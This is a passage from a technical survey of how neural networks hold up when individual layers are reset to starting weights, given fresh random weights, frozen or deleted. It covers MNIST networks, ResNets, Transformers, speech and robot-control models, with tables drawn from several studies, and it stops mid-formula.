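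The rise of 0.317 in the loss probably means that the network became less sure of many digits that it still gets right. If the loss is cross-entropy, the probability of the correct digit is, on a geometric average, about 0.73 times what it was ($e^{-0.317} \approx 0.73$). The 320 relabeled images are unlikely to account for all of the rise, because the probability of the correct digit would have to fall by a factor of about 20,000 on each of them.

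Accuracy and loss even disagree about which layer is the most robust. Resetting FC4 lowers accuracy the least, and resetting FC2 lowers it over four times as much, yet FC2 is the most robust layer by loss. This could happen if resetting FC4 mostly shrinks the gaps between the ten final scores without changing their order. For instance, multiplying every score by 0.8 would make the network less confident without changing any predicted label.

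Loss can also distinguish between different kinds of total failure. Re-randomizing either FC1 or FC4 reduces accuracy to about 10%. With FC4, the loss rises by 2.3, roughly what one would expect if the network assigned every digit the same probability. With FC1, it rises by 3.7, so the network must often assign a high probability to a wrong digit.

The choice of score matters less at the extremes. When Chatterji and colleagues rewound the modules of their ResNet-18, training loss, training error and test error followed a similar trend. Accuracy is the easiest score to compare across studies, but the 5 × 512 results are a good reason to report the loss too.

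### Repeats and thresholds

Re-initializing a layer of a given network always produces the same result, so measuring how much the result varies requires training more networks. With re-randomization, the result also varies with each random draw. Gavrikov and colleagues averaged three draws per layer, and Mason-Williams and colleagues used ten for their downloaded models. The five repeats in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of network widths were separately trained networks. Ten draws in one network can't replace these, because they don't measure variation between training runs.

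Three draws are too few for some layers. Gavrikov and colleagues report a standard error of up to 45% on a few layers in specific models. The figure may be a standard deviation or a standard error relative to the mean, because three scores between 0% and 100% can't have a standard error above about 33 percentage points. If it is a standard deviation of 45 points, the standard error of the average is 26 points with three draws, 20 with five and 14 with ten.

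Averages can also mislead when draws disagree this much. Scores of 0%, 0% and 96% average to 32%, which suggests a moderately critical layer, although no draw gave a moderate result. Testing on more images wouldn't help, because Gavrikov and colleagues already used 10,000, enough to keep the standard error of an accuracy figure to at most half a percentage point.

Researchers have no agreed threshold for a negligible loss. Chatterji and colleagues allow a training error of up to 10% in their measure of module criticality. For one analysis, Mason-Williams and colleagues required accuracy to stay "within 10%" of the original. On the 5 × 512 network, every layer except FC1 meets that standard. Only FC3, FC4 and FC5 would pass a rule that errors must not double, and no layer would pass a limit of one percentage point.

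The phrase "within 10%" is ambiguous when the original accuracy is low. For Pythia-1B, it could mean an accuracy of at least 37.7% (10 percentage points below the original) or at least 42.9% (a tenth below the original). Based on the averages after re-initialization, three of the four kinds of matrix meet the first threshold and none meet the second.

### A short checklist

- Use checkpoint 0 if it exists, and don't substitute checkpoint 1 for it.
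- State whether each unit is a single matrix or a whole block, and try both on a few blocks.
- Take fresh weights from the distribution that the network's own training code used.
- Leave normalization layers alone at first, then repeat the test with recomputed running averages.
- Report loss or a distance between outputs alongside accuracy.
- Add more draws wherever the first three disagree, and show the individual results.
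- Choose the threshold before running the test, and publish the raw scores.

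## Which layers are critical in larger networks

In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the first layer is by far the most sensitive to a reset. Larger networks contain more kinds of layer, and their critical layers are not always at the start.

### Plain stacks and residual networks

Zhang and colleagues tested two families of convolutional image networks. VGG networks are plain stacks of many convolutional layers, followed by a few fully connected layers and a linear classifier. The number in a name such as VGG-16 counts the layers that have weights. On CIFAR-10, re-initializing layers of VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers gave much the same pattern as in fully connected networks, with critical early layers and robust later ones. However, more of the early layers were critical than in the 3 × 256 network, where only the first was.

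ResNets follow a different pattern because of how they group their residual blocks. A ResNet begins with an ordinary convolution, called the stem, and ends with a linear classifier. Between them are usually four stages of several blocks each. From one stage to the next, the height and width of the image halve and the number of channels doubles, so the first block of a stage has a weight matrix on its skip connection. The skip connections of the other blocks pass the input along unchanged.

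In these networks, Zhang and colleagues found critical blocks at several depths, often at the start of a stage. They suggest thinking of each stage as a small network that, like a VGG, is sensitive at the bottom and robust higher up. Chatterji and colleagues found only one critical matrix in their ResNet-18, and it fits this description because it is in the first block of the second stage.

Every residual block that tolerated being reset to its starting weights also tolerated fresh random weights, whereas fresh random weights in any layer of the 3 × 256 network reduced that network to guessing. The ResNet's final classifier behaved more like a fully connected layer, tolerating its starting weights but not fresh ones. One likely reason is that each row of the classifier's matrix produces the score for one class. During training, the layers below can learn to produce outputs that match the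 starting rows. New rows would connect those outputs to arbitrary classes.

### How the skip connection protects a block

Zhang and colleagues suggest that residual blocks survive re-randomization because the skip connection carries much larger values than the layers it bypasses. A small made-up example shows how this works. Suppose a block receives the input (4, 1, 0), and its trained layers add (0.3, 0.5, −0.2) to it. After re-randomization, they add (−0.2, 0.3, 0.4) instead:

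$$\text{trained: } (4, 1, 0) + (0.3, 0.5, -0.2) = (4.3, 1.5, -0.2)$$

$$\text{reset: } (4, 1, 0) + (-0.2, 0.3, 0.4) = (3.8, 1.3, 0.4)$$

The angle between the two outputs is only about 8 degrees, so the next block receives roughly the same input as before. If a plain layer without a skip connection had learned to output (4.3, 1.5, −0.2) and a reset changed this to (−0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the angle would be about 100 degrees. The next layer would then receive an input unrelated to what it learned to use.

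The reset removes the block's trained contribution and adds noise. The skip connection makes the noise unimportant as long as it is small compared with the input, which explains why new random weights do no more harm than old ones. But the skip connection can't replace the trained contribution, so the block is still critical if later layers depend on the 0.5 that the trained block added to the second number.

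The skip connection offers less protection in the first block of a stage. This block computes $F(x) + W_s x$, where $W_s$ is the skip connection's weight matrix. Resetting the whole block randomizes both terms, so the block's input reaches later layers only through random weights.

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested a downloaded ResNet-34 on ImageNet after replacing the weights of one matrix at a time with new random values. Random guessing would be right on 0.1% of the photographs.

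| Matrix reset | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.3 |
| Stem convolution | 0.4 |
| First convolution of a block | 2.5 |
| Second convolution of a block | 36.4 |
| Convolution on a skip connection | 15.8 |
| Final classifier | 0.1 |

The stem and the classifier have no skip connection around them, and resetting either one destroys the network's performance. Resetting a convolution on a skip connection does slightly less damage, presumably because the block's other convolutions still pass on some useful information.

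The result for the first convolution of a block is harder to reconcile with the finding that the network still works when whole blocks are re-randomized. The trained second convolution may turn the random values it receives into a large error, and the skip connection protects only against small errors. The normalization layer's outdated running averages may add to the damage, since this layer and a ReLU come directly after the first convolution in a standard ResNet-34 block.

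### Harder tasks and deeper networks

Zhang and colleagues trained the same kinds of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs. More blocks were sensitive to resetting in the ImageNet networks, including many whose skip connections pass the input along unchanged. The difference was clearest in smaller networks such as ResNet-18, which has eight blocks.

The paper also gives the average test error for three larger networks after re-initializing one block. The averages exclude the first block of each stage, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

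| Network | Blocks averaged | CIFAR-10 error, trained (%) | CIFAR-10 error, one block reset (%) | ImageNet error, trained (%) | ImageNet error, one block reset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 29 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 |
| ResNet-152 | 46 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 |

Resetting a block raises the error rate by about three times as many percentage points on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. However, the ImageNet networks make about four times as many errors before any reset. For ResNet-50, the reset increases the number of errors by 11% on ImageNet and by 16% on CIFAR-10. The two deeper networks also show a slightly larger relative increase on CIFAR-10. The averages for these large networks are therefore weak evidence that a harder task makes more blocks necessary. The results for ResNet-18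 are better evidence, because individual blocks that were robust on CIFAR-10 were sensitive on ImageNet.

The averages also hide differences between blocks. On ImageNet, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 is larger than the average damage of 3.8 points, so a few blocks must account for much of the damage. For example, one block that added 21 points and eleven that added 2 points each would produce roughly these figures.

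Resetting a block does much less damage in deeper networks, with the average falling by more than 80% from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 on both datasets. Part of the reason may be that the deeper networks have blocks they don't need, but they may also divide the same work among more blocks. On ImageNet, the average damage multiplied by the number of blocks is 31 points for both ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. That fits either explanation, since the total would stay the same if the 17 additional blocks did nothing or if every block did a little less.

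### Transformers

Most language models are Transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A Vision Transformer (ViT) processes small square patches of an image in the same way. Each Transformer block has two parts. The attention part combines information from different positions in the sequence, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then processes each position separately, using two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them. An MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention. In all three architectures, a skip connection runs around each part.

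The 2022 version of *Are All Layers Created Equal?* extended the reset test to all three architectures and added a text dataset, LM1B, which contains about a billion words. According to the summary by Mason-Williams and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found robust and critical layers in them too.

Mason-Williams and colleagues then measured the effect for each kind of matrix in four downloaded models. They tested the ViT on ImageNet and the three language models on Wikipedia articles. For the language models, accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. Each figure below is an average over all the blocks in the model.

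| Matrix reset | ViT, fresh draw | GPT-2, fresh draw | GPT-2 Large, fresh draw | Pythia-1B, fresh draw | Pythia-1B, starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 39.1 | 43.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Attention, input matrix | 77.8 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| Attention, output matrix | 77.5 | 35.4 | 43.0 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| MLP, first matrix | 52.8 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| MLP, second matrix | 71.8 | 35.4 | 42.4 | 41.0 | 41.1 |

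Many of these matrices could be random with little effect on accuracy. In GPT-2 Large, replacing the attention input matrix of one block with new random values lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points on average. The results for the other models are less extreme, but the average loss exceeds 10 points only for the first MLP matrix in the ViT and in Pythia-1B.

The layers outside the blocks are much more sensitive. Resetting either the ViT's final classifier or the layer that turns patches into lists of numbers reduced its accuracy to 0.1%, the level of guessing. In the two GPT-2 models, Mason-Williams and colleagues also reset the position embedding, a table that encodes where each token is in the text. Accuracy fell to 7.3% in GPT-2 and 8.9% in GPT-2 Large. These models add the position embedding to a separate list of numbers for the token itself, which the reset does not change. That may be why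 they still predict some tokens correctly.

In the MLP part, resetting the first matrix does more harm than resetting the second in all four models, although the difference in the two GPT-2 models is small and could be due to chance. In ResNet-34 blocks, resetting the first convolution also does more harm than resetting the second. In both cases, the reason may be that the trained second layer can turn meaningless inputs from the reset first layer into large outputs. The attention matrices show no consistent order.

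The spread of the results indicates that some blocks are much more sensitive than others. Resetting the second MLP matrix in one block of the ViT leaves an average accuracy of 71.8%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The model has twelve blocks, and Mason-Williams and colleagues drew new weights ten times for each, so the standard deviation over the 120 resets is about 21 points. If resetting this matrix left accuracy at 78% in eleven blocks and reduced it to zero in the twelfth, the average would be 71.5% and the standard deviation about 22 points. Both are close to the real figures, so one block probably causes most of the drop in accuracy.

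For the first MLP matrix, accuracy averages 52.8%, with an even larger standard deviation of about 31 points. Some blocks must tolerate the reset well while others fail almost completely, so the average doesn't describe a typical block.

The averages don't show where the sensitive blocks are. They are plausibly at the beginning and end of the network, because *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2025) found that the middle layers of trained Transformers resemble one another more than they resemble the first or last layers. It also found that a model can skip layers on some kinds of problem.

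GPT-2 Large tolerates resets better than the smaller GPT-2 for every kind of matrix. It has 774 million weights in 36 blocks, compared with about 127 million in 12 blocks. But Pythia-1B, with about a billion weights in 16 blocks, is more sensitive than GPT-2 Large throughout, and for the first MLP matrix it loses 15 points while the smaller GPT-2 loses 4. Sensitivity across the three models therefore doesn't consistently follow the number of weights or the number of blocks. The models also differ in their training data, starting weights and block arrangement, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

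In Pythia-1B, the two kinds of reset give nearly the same accuracy, whereas in the 5 × 512 network their accuracies differ by 47 to 86 points.

### Speech recognition and robot control

Zhou and colleagues studied the Conformer, a speech recognition network that adds convolutions to the Transformer design. They trained three sizes, with 10, 31 and 119 million weights, on about 960 hours of recorded speech, and measured the share of words each network got wrong. Each network had 16 or 17 large Conformer layers, and they reset one whole layer at a time. The larger networks had more robust layers. In the largest, re-randomizing any one of several layers caused almost no increase in error, consistently over five training runs. Re-initialization usually gave slightly better results than re-randomization, but the pattern across layers was similar.

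They also re-randomized layers at various points during training. Early on, the more robust layers were scattered through the network, and the difference between robust and critical layers became clear only later. The higher layers were more likely to be critical, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues saw in VGG networks. A rule based on depth alone would therefore misidentify the critical layers in one of the two architectures.

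*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* describes tests on networks that control two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco. Each network uses camera images to guide an arm to a target. Some networks were trained with domain randomization, which constantly changes the colors and textures of everything except the target. Some received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints in addition to the images. Each network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer that carries information from one moment to the next, and an output layer.

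In general, the later layers tolerated being reset to their weights from after a few epochs of training, and the Fetch networks' output layers even tolerated being reset to their starting weights. The networks trained with domain randomization were less tolerant of weights from early and intermediate checkpoints, as one would expect if the harder task took longer to learn. The most extreme case was a Jaco network trained with domain randomization and without joint information. All of its layers were necessary, and it continued to improve for much longer than the others.

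The recurrent layer was robust in nearly all the networks, but some of them still used memory. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* tested this in a second experiment by fixing the recurrent layer's internal state at its average value, which stops the layer from carrying information forward. The Fetch networks trained without domain randomization still reached the target about 99% of the time. For those trained with domain randomization, success fell from 98% to 66% without joint information and from nearly 100% to 84% with joint information. Random recurrent weights could apparently carry the information well enough, because the trained layers around them could use it.

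### Fifty ResNet-50s trained in different ways

Most of these comparisons vary the architecture or the task, but Gavrikov and colleagues compared training methods, using fifty ResNet-50s all trained on ImageNet. In each network, they gave one convolution or classifier layer at a time new random weights. They measured the layer's criticality as the cosine distance, in percent, between the network's outputs before and after the reset.

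The stem convolution, the final classifier, and the convolution on the skip connection at the start of the first stage were critical in all fifty networks. The corresponding skip-connection convolutions in later stages and the first convolution in each stage were often critical too, with more exceptions deeper in the network. Among the other layers, the 1 × 1 convolutions, which combine the channels at a single position, tended to be more critical than the 3 × 3 convolutions, which also take in neighboring positions.

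No layer was robust in every network. For example, the 3 × 3 convolution in the last block of the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but its criticality was 95% in a network trained with PixMix, a method that mixes training photographs with complex images such as fractals. The PixMix networks had the highest average criticality of the fifty networks and contained no robust layers.

The PixMix networks were unusual even among networks trained on altered pictures, a technique called data augmentation. Other augmentation methods mostly raised average criticality slightly. They all raised it for certain layers in the last stage, which Gavrikov and colleagues tentatively connect with shape recognition. Earlier research had found that these augmentations make networks rely more on shapes, and deeper layers tend to respond to more complex features. The higher criticality and the greater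 reliance on shapes occur together, but that doesn't establish that one causes the other.

Adversarial training had a stronger effect. This method trains a network on pictures that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause mistakes, so that the network learns to resist such changes. Average criticality rose in proportion to the size of the changes the algorithm could make. Most of the increase was in the first two stages, while the last stage stayed about the same or became slightly less critical. Gavrikov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that networks use more of their capacity when trained against stronger attacks.

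Another possibility is that the highest-scoring class has a smaller lead in adversarially trained networks. If a reset reduces that lead by 2, a network with a lead of 5 will keep its prediction, but one with a lead of 1 will change it. The second network would then get a higher criticality score even if both depended equally on the layer. Comparing the changes in the final scores, before they are converted to probabilities, would help to separate the two explanations.

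Three of the four self-supervised methods, DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV, had nearly the opposite effect. In self-supervised learning, a network first learns from pictures without labels, for instance by learning to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. These networks used labels only afterwards, to train the classifier. The three methods produced many robust layers in the last three stages and slightly more critical layers near the start. The fourth, SimCLRv2, produced no robust layers, and its pattern looked more like that of PixMix. Knowing only that a network was self-supervised is therefore not enough to predict which layers are robust.

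Modern training recipes, which train for longer than the original 90 epochs and combine many small improvements, also made the first two residual blocks more critical and the deeper layers less so. These networks are more accurate on many datasets, so more robust layers don't necessarily indicate poor training. Across all fifty networks, criticality and accuracy are only weakly linked.

Apart from the scoring method, the main uncertainty in these results is chance variation between training runs. Gavrikov and colleagues mostly compare individual published networks, so a difference between two of them could be partly due to different random starts. Three fresh draws per layer can't rule this out, and on a few layers the results varied widely between draws. The contrast between 36% and 95% for a single convolution could therefore be exaggerated. Trends that hold across several networks, such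 as the steady rise with stronger adversarial attacks, are more reliable.

### Weight decay and normalization

Weight decay and batch normalization are part of most practical training methods, but Zhang and colleagues left both out of their main experiments. To check whether this had produced the contrast between layers, Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with each one separately and with both together. These are the test errors, in percent, for two of the architectures:

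| Network and dataset | Neither | Weight decay | Batch normalization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.8 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 25.0 |

The contrast between robust and critical layers remained pronounced under these different training conditions. Using both methods reduced the error by 28% to 40%, so the contrast isn't just a side effect of poor training. Weight decay moves every layer away from its starting values, but apparently many layers can still be reset to them without much harm.

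Zhou and colleagues, however, concluded that batch normalization hinders the formation of robust layers. When they trained the largest Conformer with it, the network was less robust to both kinds of reset. When they used group normalization instead, more layers tolerated re-randomization.

Their results could also come from outdated running averages. Group normalization doesn't use them, because it computes its mean and standard deviation from groups of channels in the current input. So a layer could be equally unimportant in both networks but look critical in the one with batch normalization.

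The same concern applies to the fifty ResNet-50s, because they all use batch normalization. If some training methods produce stored averages that fit random weights especially badly, those methods will appear to make more layers critical. Part of the difference between training methods could come from this mismatch.

### Can the architecture alone identify the robust layers?

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that one can usually identify robust layers from the architecture alone. Their tighter bound on a network's error relies on guessing the robust layers this way.

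The later results support a narrower claim, that the architecture helps to identify layers that are likely to be critical, especially those without a skip connection around them. The first layer was critical in every ResNet-50 and in the downloaded ResNet-34 and ViT. The final classifier was also critical in these networks, at least when it was given fresh random weights. But the bound depends on knowing which layers are robust, and that varies more with the training method, the task and the size of the network. For example, a layer that looks safe to reset in an ordinary ResNet-50 may be critical in one trained with PixMix.

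This is less damaging to the theory than it may seem, because researchers choose the training method before training starts and could base their guess on it as well as on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a researcher can write down $K$ guesses in advance, each a different list of layers, and use whichever gives the best bound. Doing so loosens the bound by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Going from 10 lists to 1,000 would only triple the logarithm.

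The fifty networks do not directly show that the guess would fail, either. The bound concerns resetting a layer to its starting weights, whereas Gavrikov and colleagues used new random weights. A layer can tolerate the first kind of reset but not the second, as the ResNet classifier does. They also reset single convolutions, while the original claim about ResNets concerned whole blocks. A direct test would train ResNet-50s with different methods, save each network's starting weights (checkpoint 0), and compare which whole blocks tolerate being reset to them.

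## Resetting several layers at once, freezing them or removing them

The results so far come from resetting one layer or block at a time. Zhang and colleagues also reset several together to test their "joint robustness". They found that layers that are robust when reset individually are generally not robust when reset together.

### Which groups a network tolerates

In the 5 × 256 network trained on MNIST, each of the five layers above the first is robust when reset alone. When Zhang and colleagues reset all five together, the network failed. Resetting two of every three layers gave slightly better results. Resetting every other layer worked, so about half the layers could return to their starting weights at once.

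ResNets showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. The first group contained every residual block except the first one in each stage. ResNet-18 was relatively robust to resetting this group, but the deeper networks were not. The group's size must be part of the reason, since it has 4 blocks in ResNet-18, 12 in ResNet-50 and 46 in ResNet-152.

Resetting smaller groups of layers did less damage. In ResNet-50, resetting only blocks from the first and last stages did slightly less damage, and resetting every other block did even less, although that meant resetting about six of the twelve blocks instead of about four. The spacing of the resets therefore seems to matter as well as their number. ResNet-152 also did much better when the group contained only about half of its layers. Zhang and colleagues note that one could in principle test every possible group. That would take 4,096 tests for the 12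 blocks of ResNet-50 and about 70 trillion for the 46 blocks of ResNet-152.

A separate experiment in the same paper tested resets that were far apart in a small ResNet with four stages of four blocks each. It gave new random weights to one block in each of one, two or four stages. The intact network classified 90.08% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Accuracy fell by 0.44 percentage points with one block reset, 0.95 with two and 1.84 with four, so the damage was nearly proportional to the number of blocks reset.

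The damage from single resets does not add up to the failure seen when large groups of blocks are reset. Resetting one block of ResNet-152 raises its error on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 points on average. If these increases simply added up, resetting all 46 blocks would give an error of about 18%, far below the chance level of 90%. The failure of the full group therefore suggests that resetting nearby blocks together does more harm than the sum of resetting each one alone.

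### How small errors build up

Resetting layers can damage a network without lowering its accuracy until enough damage builds up. Suppose the network's final score for the correct digit is 5 higher than its score for the next-best digit, and each reset reduces this lead by 1.2. After four resets the lead is 0.2, so the prediction is still correct, but a fifth reset makes the network choose the wrong digit.

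Errors can also grow on their way through the network, because a reset layer may receive an input that earlier resets have already distorted. Let $e_k$ be the error in the output of layer $k$, relative to the size of that output. A simple model is

$$e_k = a_k\,e_{k-1} + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the new error that layer $k$ adds, which is zero if the layer is intact, and $a_k$ is the share of the incoming error that it passes on. A random layer treats all directions alike, so $a_k$ should be near 1. A trained layer responds most strongly to the directions it learned to use, so if the error is spread over many other directions, $a_k$ might be 0.5.

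If each reset layer adds an error of $\varepsilon_k = 0.1$, three resets in a row produce an error of 0.3. If an intact layer follows each of the first two resets and halves the accumulated error, the error goes from 0.1 to 0.05, then to 0.15 and 0.075, and ends at 0.175. This total is a little over half as large because the trained layers between the resets remove some of the error. This would explain why resetting every other layer works, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure these errors. A direct test would reset the same number of layers in adjacent and alternating positions.

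### Layers that never train, and layers that aren't there

The joint failure could mean that the task requires those layers to be trained. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained two new versions of the network. In one, they froze every residual block except the first in each stage at its random initial weights. In the other, they removed those blocks before training. The table compares the test errors of both versions with that of the normally trained network and with the average error after resetting a single block.

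| Network and dataset | Full network (%) | One block reset (%) | Blocks frozen (%) | Blocks removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
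| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The last column gives one figure per dataset because the three architectures differ only in the number of blocks per stage. Removing all but the first block of each stage turns them into the same network, with four blocks between the stem and the classifier.

Freezing blocks during training does much less harm than resetting the same blocks together after training. In both cases, the blocks have their random starting weights, but only in the frozen network did the other layers learn to work with those weights. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-152 with 46 frozen blocks has an error rate only 0.63 percentage points higher than the full network. Training those blocks is therefore almost unnecessary for the task, even though a normally trained network fails when they are reset.

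The network's failure when several individually robust layers are reset together suggests that training those layers did contribute, and that resetting just one was harmless because the other layers had learned enough without that layer's training. Adding up the weights of individually robust layers therefore overstates how many of a network's weights are unnecessary.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the random layers are needed to maintain accuracy, because removing them leaves a large gap. The figures support this for the two deeper networks. Freezing the blocks gives an error 5.5 points lower than removing them for ResNet-101 and 5.8 points lower for ResNet-152. Training them gives an error 8.7 and 9.8 points lower than removal, so random blocks provide roughly 60% of the benefit of trained ones.

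The claim fails for ResNet-50. Its error is 2.9 points higher with the frozen blocks than with those blocks removed, and freezing them is also worse than removing them on CIFAR-10.

The contrast is odd because the frozen networks all have the same four trainable blocks and differ only in the number of random blocks. On ImageNet, the error is 41.50% with no random blocks, 44.36% with 12, 36.03% with 29 and 35.75% with 46. If random blocks were simply useful, 12 should lower the error a little, and if they only added noise, 46 should raise it the most. The table gives no spread over repeated training runs for the frozen networks, so an unusually poor ResNet-50 run could be responsible. Differences in the scale of the starting weights could also matter. Repeating the experiment with several random starts, and with more numbers of random blocks between 0 and 46, would help to explain the contrast.

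### Deleting a block after training

Researchers can also delete a block from a network that has finished training, which gives the other layers no chance to adapt. Suppose a residual block receives the input $x$, its trained layers compute $F_T(x)$, and the same layers with random weights compute $F_0(x)$. The block's output is then

$$\text{trained: } x + F_T(x) \qquad \text{reset: } x + F_0(x) \qquad \text{deleted: } x$$

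Deleting a block is in effect resetting its weights to zero, so that it only passes on its input. Deletion therefore measures how much the network depends on anything else the block does, whereas a reset, which puts an untrained block in its place, measures how much the network depends on the block's training.

Resetting a block and deleting it should give similar results when $F_0(x)$ is small compared with $x$. In the earlier made-up example, resetting the block turned its output by about 8 degrees, and deleting it would turn it by about 6. If the random weights are large, a reset adds enough noise to do more harm than deletion. Re-initialization can do less harm than deletion, because later layers may have learned to use the output of the block's starting weights, which deletion removes.

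Removing a layer from a plain stack can give a completely different result from re-initializing it, since no skip connection carries $x$ past the missing layer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 15-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with 128 channels throughout, so that any layer could be removed without a size mismatch. Deleting any one layer reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Yet in the VGG networks that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same dataset, many of the later layers could be re-initialized with little harm; their starting weights still gave the next layer usable input.

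Veit and colleagues then deleted blocks one at a time from a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks. Only deleting the blocks that change the size of the image caused a noticeable loss of accuracy, and that loss was modest. A 200-layer network gave similar results on ImageNet. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more randomly chosen blocks together, reaching about 20% with ten blocks gone, and also as they shuffled the order of the blocks more.

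They explain this by counting the paths through the network. With two blocks, the output is

$$y_2 = x + F_1(x) + F_2\bigl(x + F_1(x)\bigr)$$

Information can go through both blocks, through either one alone, or around both, so there are four paths. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. A VGG network, viewed layer by layer, has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it. Veit and colleagues therefore compare a ResNet to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined answer changes little when one model is removed.

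Path counting explains why a ResNet can still work after a deletion, but it doesn't predict how well the network will work. Deleting ten blocks leaves one path in 1,024, yet the network classifies about 80% of the images correctly. Deleting any block removes the same number of paths, but some blocks matter more than others. The paths that remain must differ greatly in how much they contribute.

### Single layers in language models

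Each Transformer layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so researchers can delete a layer in the same way. In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

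In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. According to the 2025 version, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions without further training. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The models spread their predictions over many tokens rather than repeating one. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Without the first layer, the rest of the network receives inputs unlike any it was trained on.

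A model that keeps most of its next-token predictions may still fail to solve problems. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, cut accuracy on mathematics problems by 60% to 80%. These layers are well inside the network, and Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23. The same layers remained critical after three kinds of further training, including reinforcement learning. On a test of factual recall, the worst losses were only 10% to 30%.

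Part of this difference could come from the length of the answers. If a deletion gives each step of a solution a 5% chance of going wrong, a one-step answer is right 95% of the time, but a 20-step solution only about 36%. But length alone can't explain why layer 23 matters so much more than most other layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found similar sharp drops when models wrote code, at places that varied with the model and the task.

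A critical layer may also look unimportant from its output. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found that layer 16 of the language model OLMo barely changes the direction of the residual stream, yet deleting it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. They attribute this to a "snowball effect", in which later layers amplify a small change. Whether a layer is critical or robust can also depend on the task, since removing layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on one mathematics dataset but only 1% on a programming dataset.

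### Several layers in language models

Most layers of a language model may be removable one at a time, but far fewer can be removed together. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested 31 layers of LLaMA-2-7B and found that removing any one of 21 of them raised perplexity by less than 0.5. For the best selections reported, perplexity was 7.9 with four layers removed and 14.2 with eight. Going from four to eight therefore added 6.3, whereas four removals at less than 0.5 each would have added less than 2.

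The size of the interaction between deleted layers varies. In *No Free Swap* (2026), deleting layer 5 or layer 15 from GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5.1% and 5.4% respectively, and deleting both raised it by 11.8%. This is slightly more than the 10.8% expected from independent effects, which would multiply because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Deleting three layers raised perplexity by 22.3%, compared with about 17% if each deletion independently raised it by 5.5%. *Six Layers Less* (2026) found a sudden jump in errors when the number of layers removed from the audio encoder of the speech recognition model Whisper went from six to seven.

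Wietrzykowski (2026) reports a widely different figure in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*. Setting nine layers labeled redundant to zero in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, raised perplexity from 22.6 to over 15 million. But the label came from replacing each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbors' weights, a milder change than deletion. The nine also appear to include the first and last layers, which have only one neighbor each and show a change of exactly zero. The result therefore can't show that nine layers fail together when each can be removed alone.

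Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, provide the most systematic evidence. They divided four language models into groups of two layers and removed every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model), testing about 53,000 altered models. In each original model, three to five groups, usually the first ones, were critical, meaning that removing any one of them alone more than doubled perplexity.

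For any two groups $i$ and $j$, they computed the interaction

$$\mu(i,j) = c(i,j) - c(i) - c(j)$$

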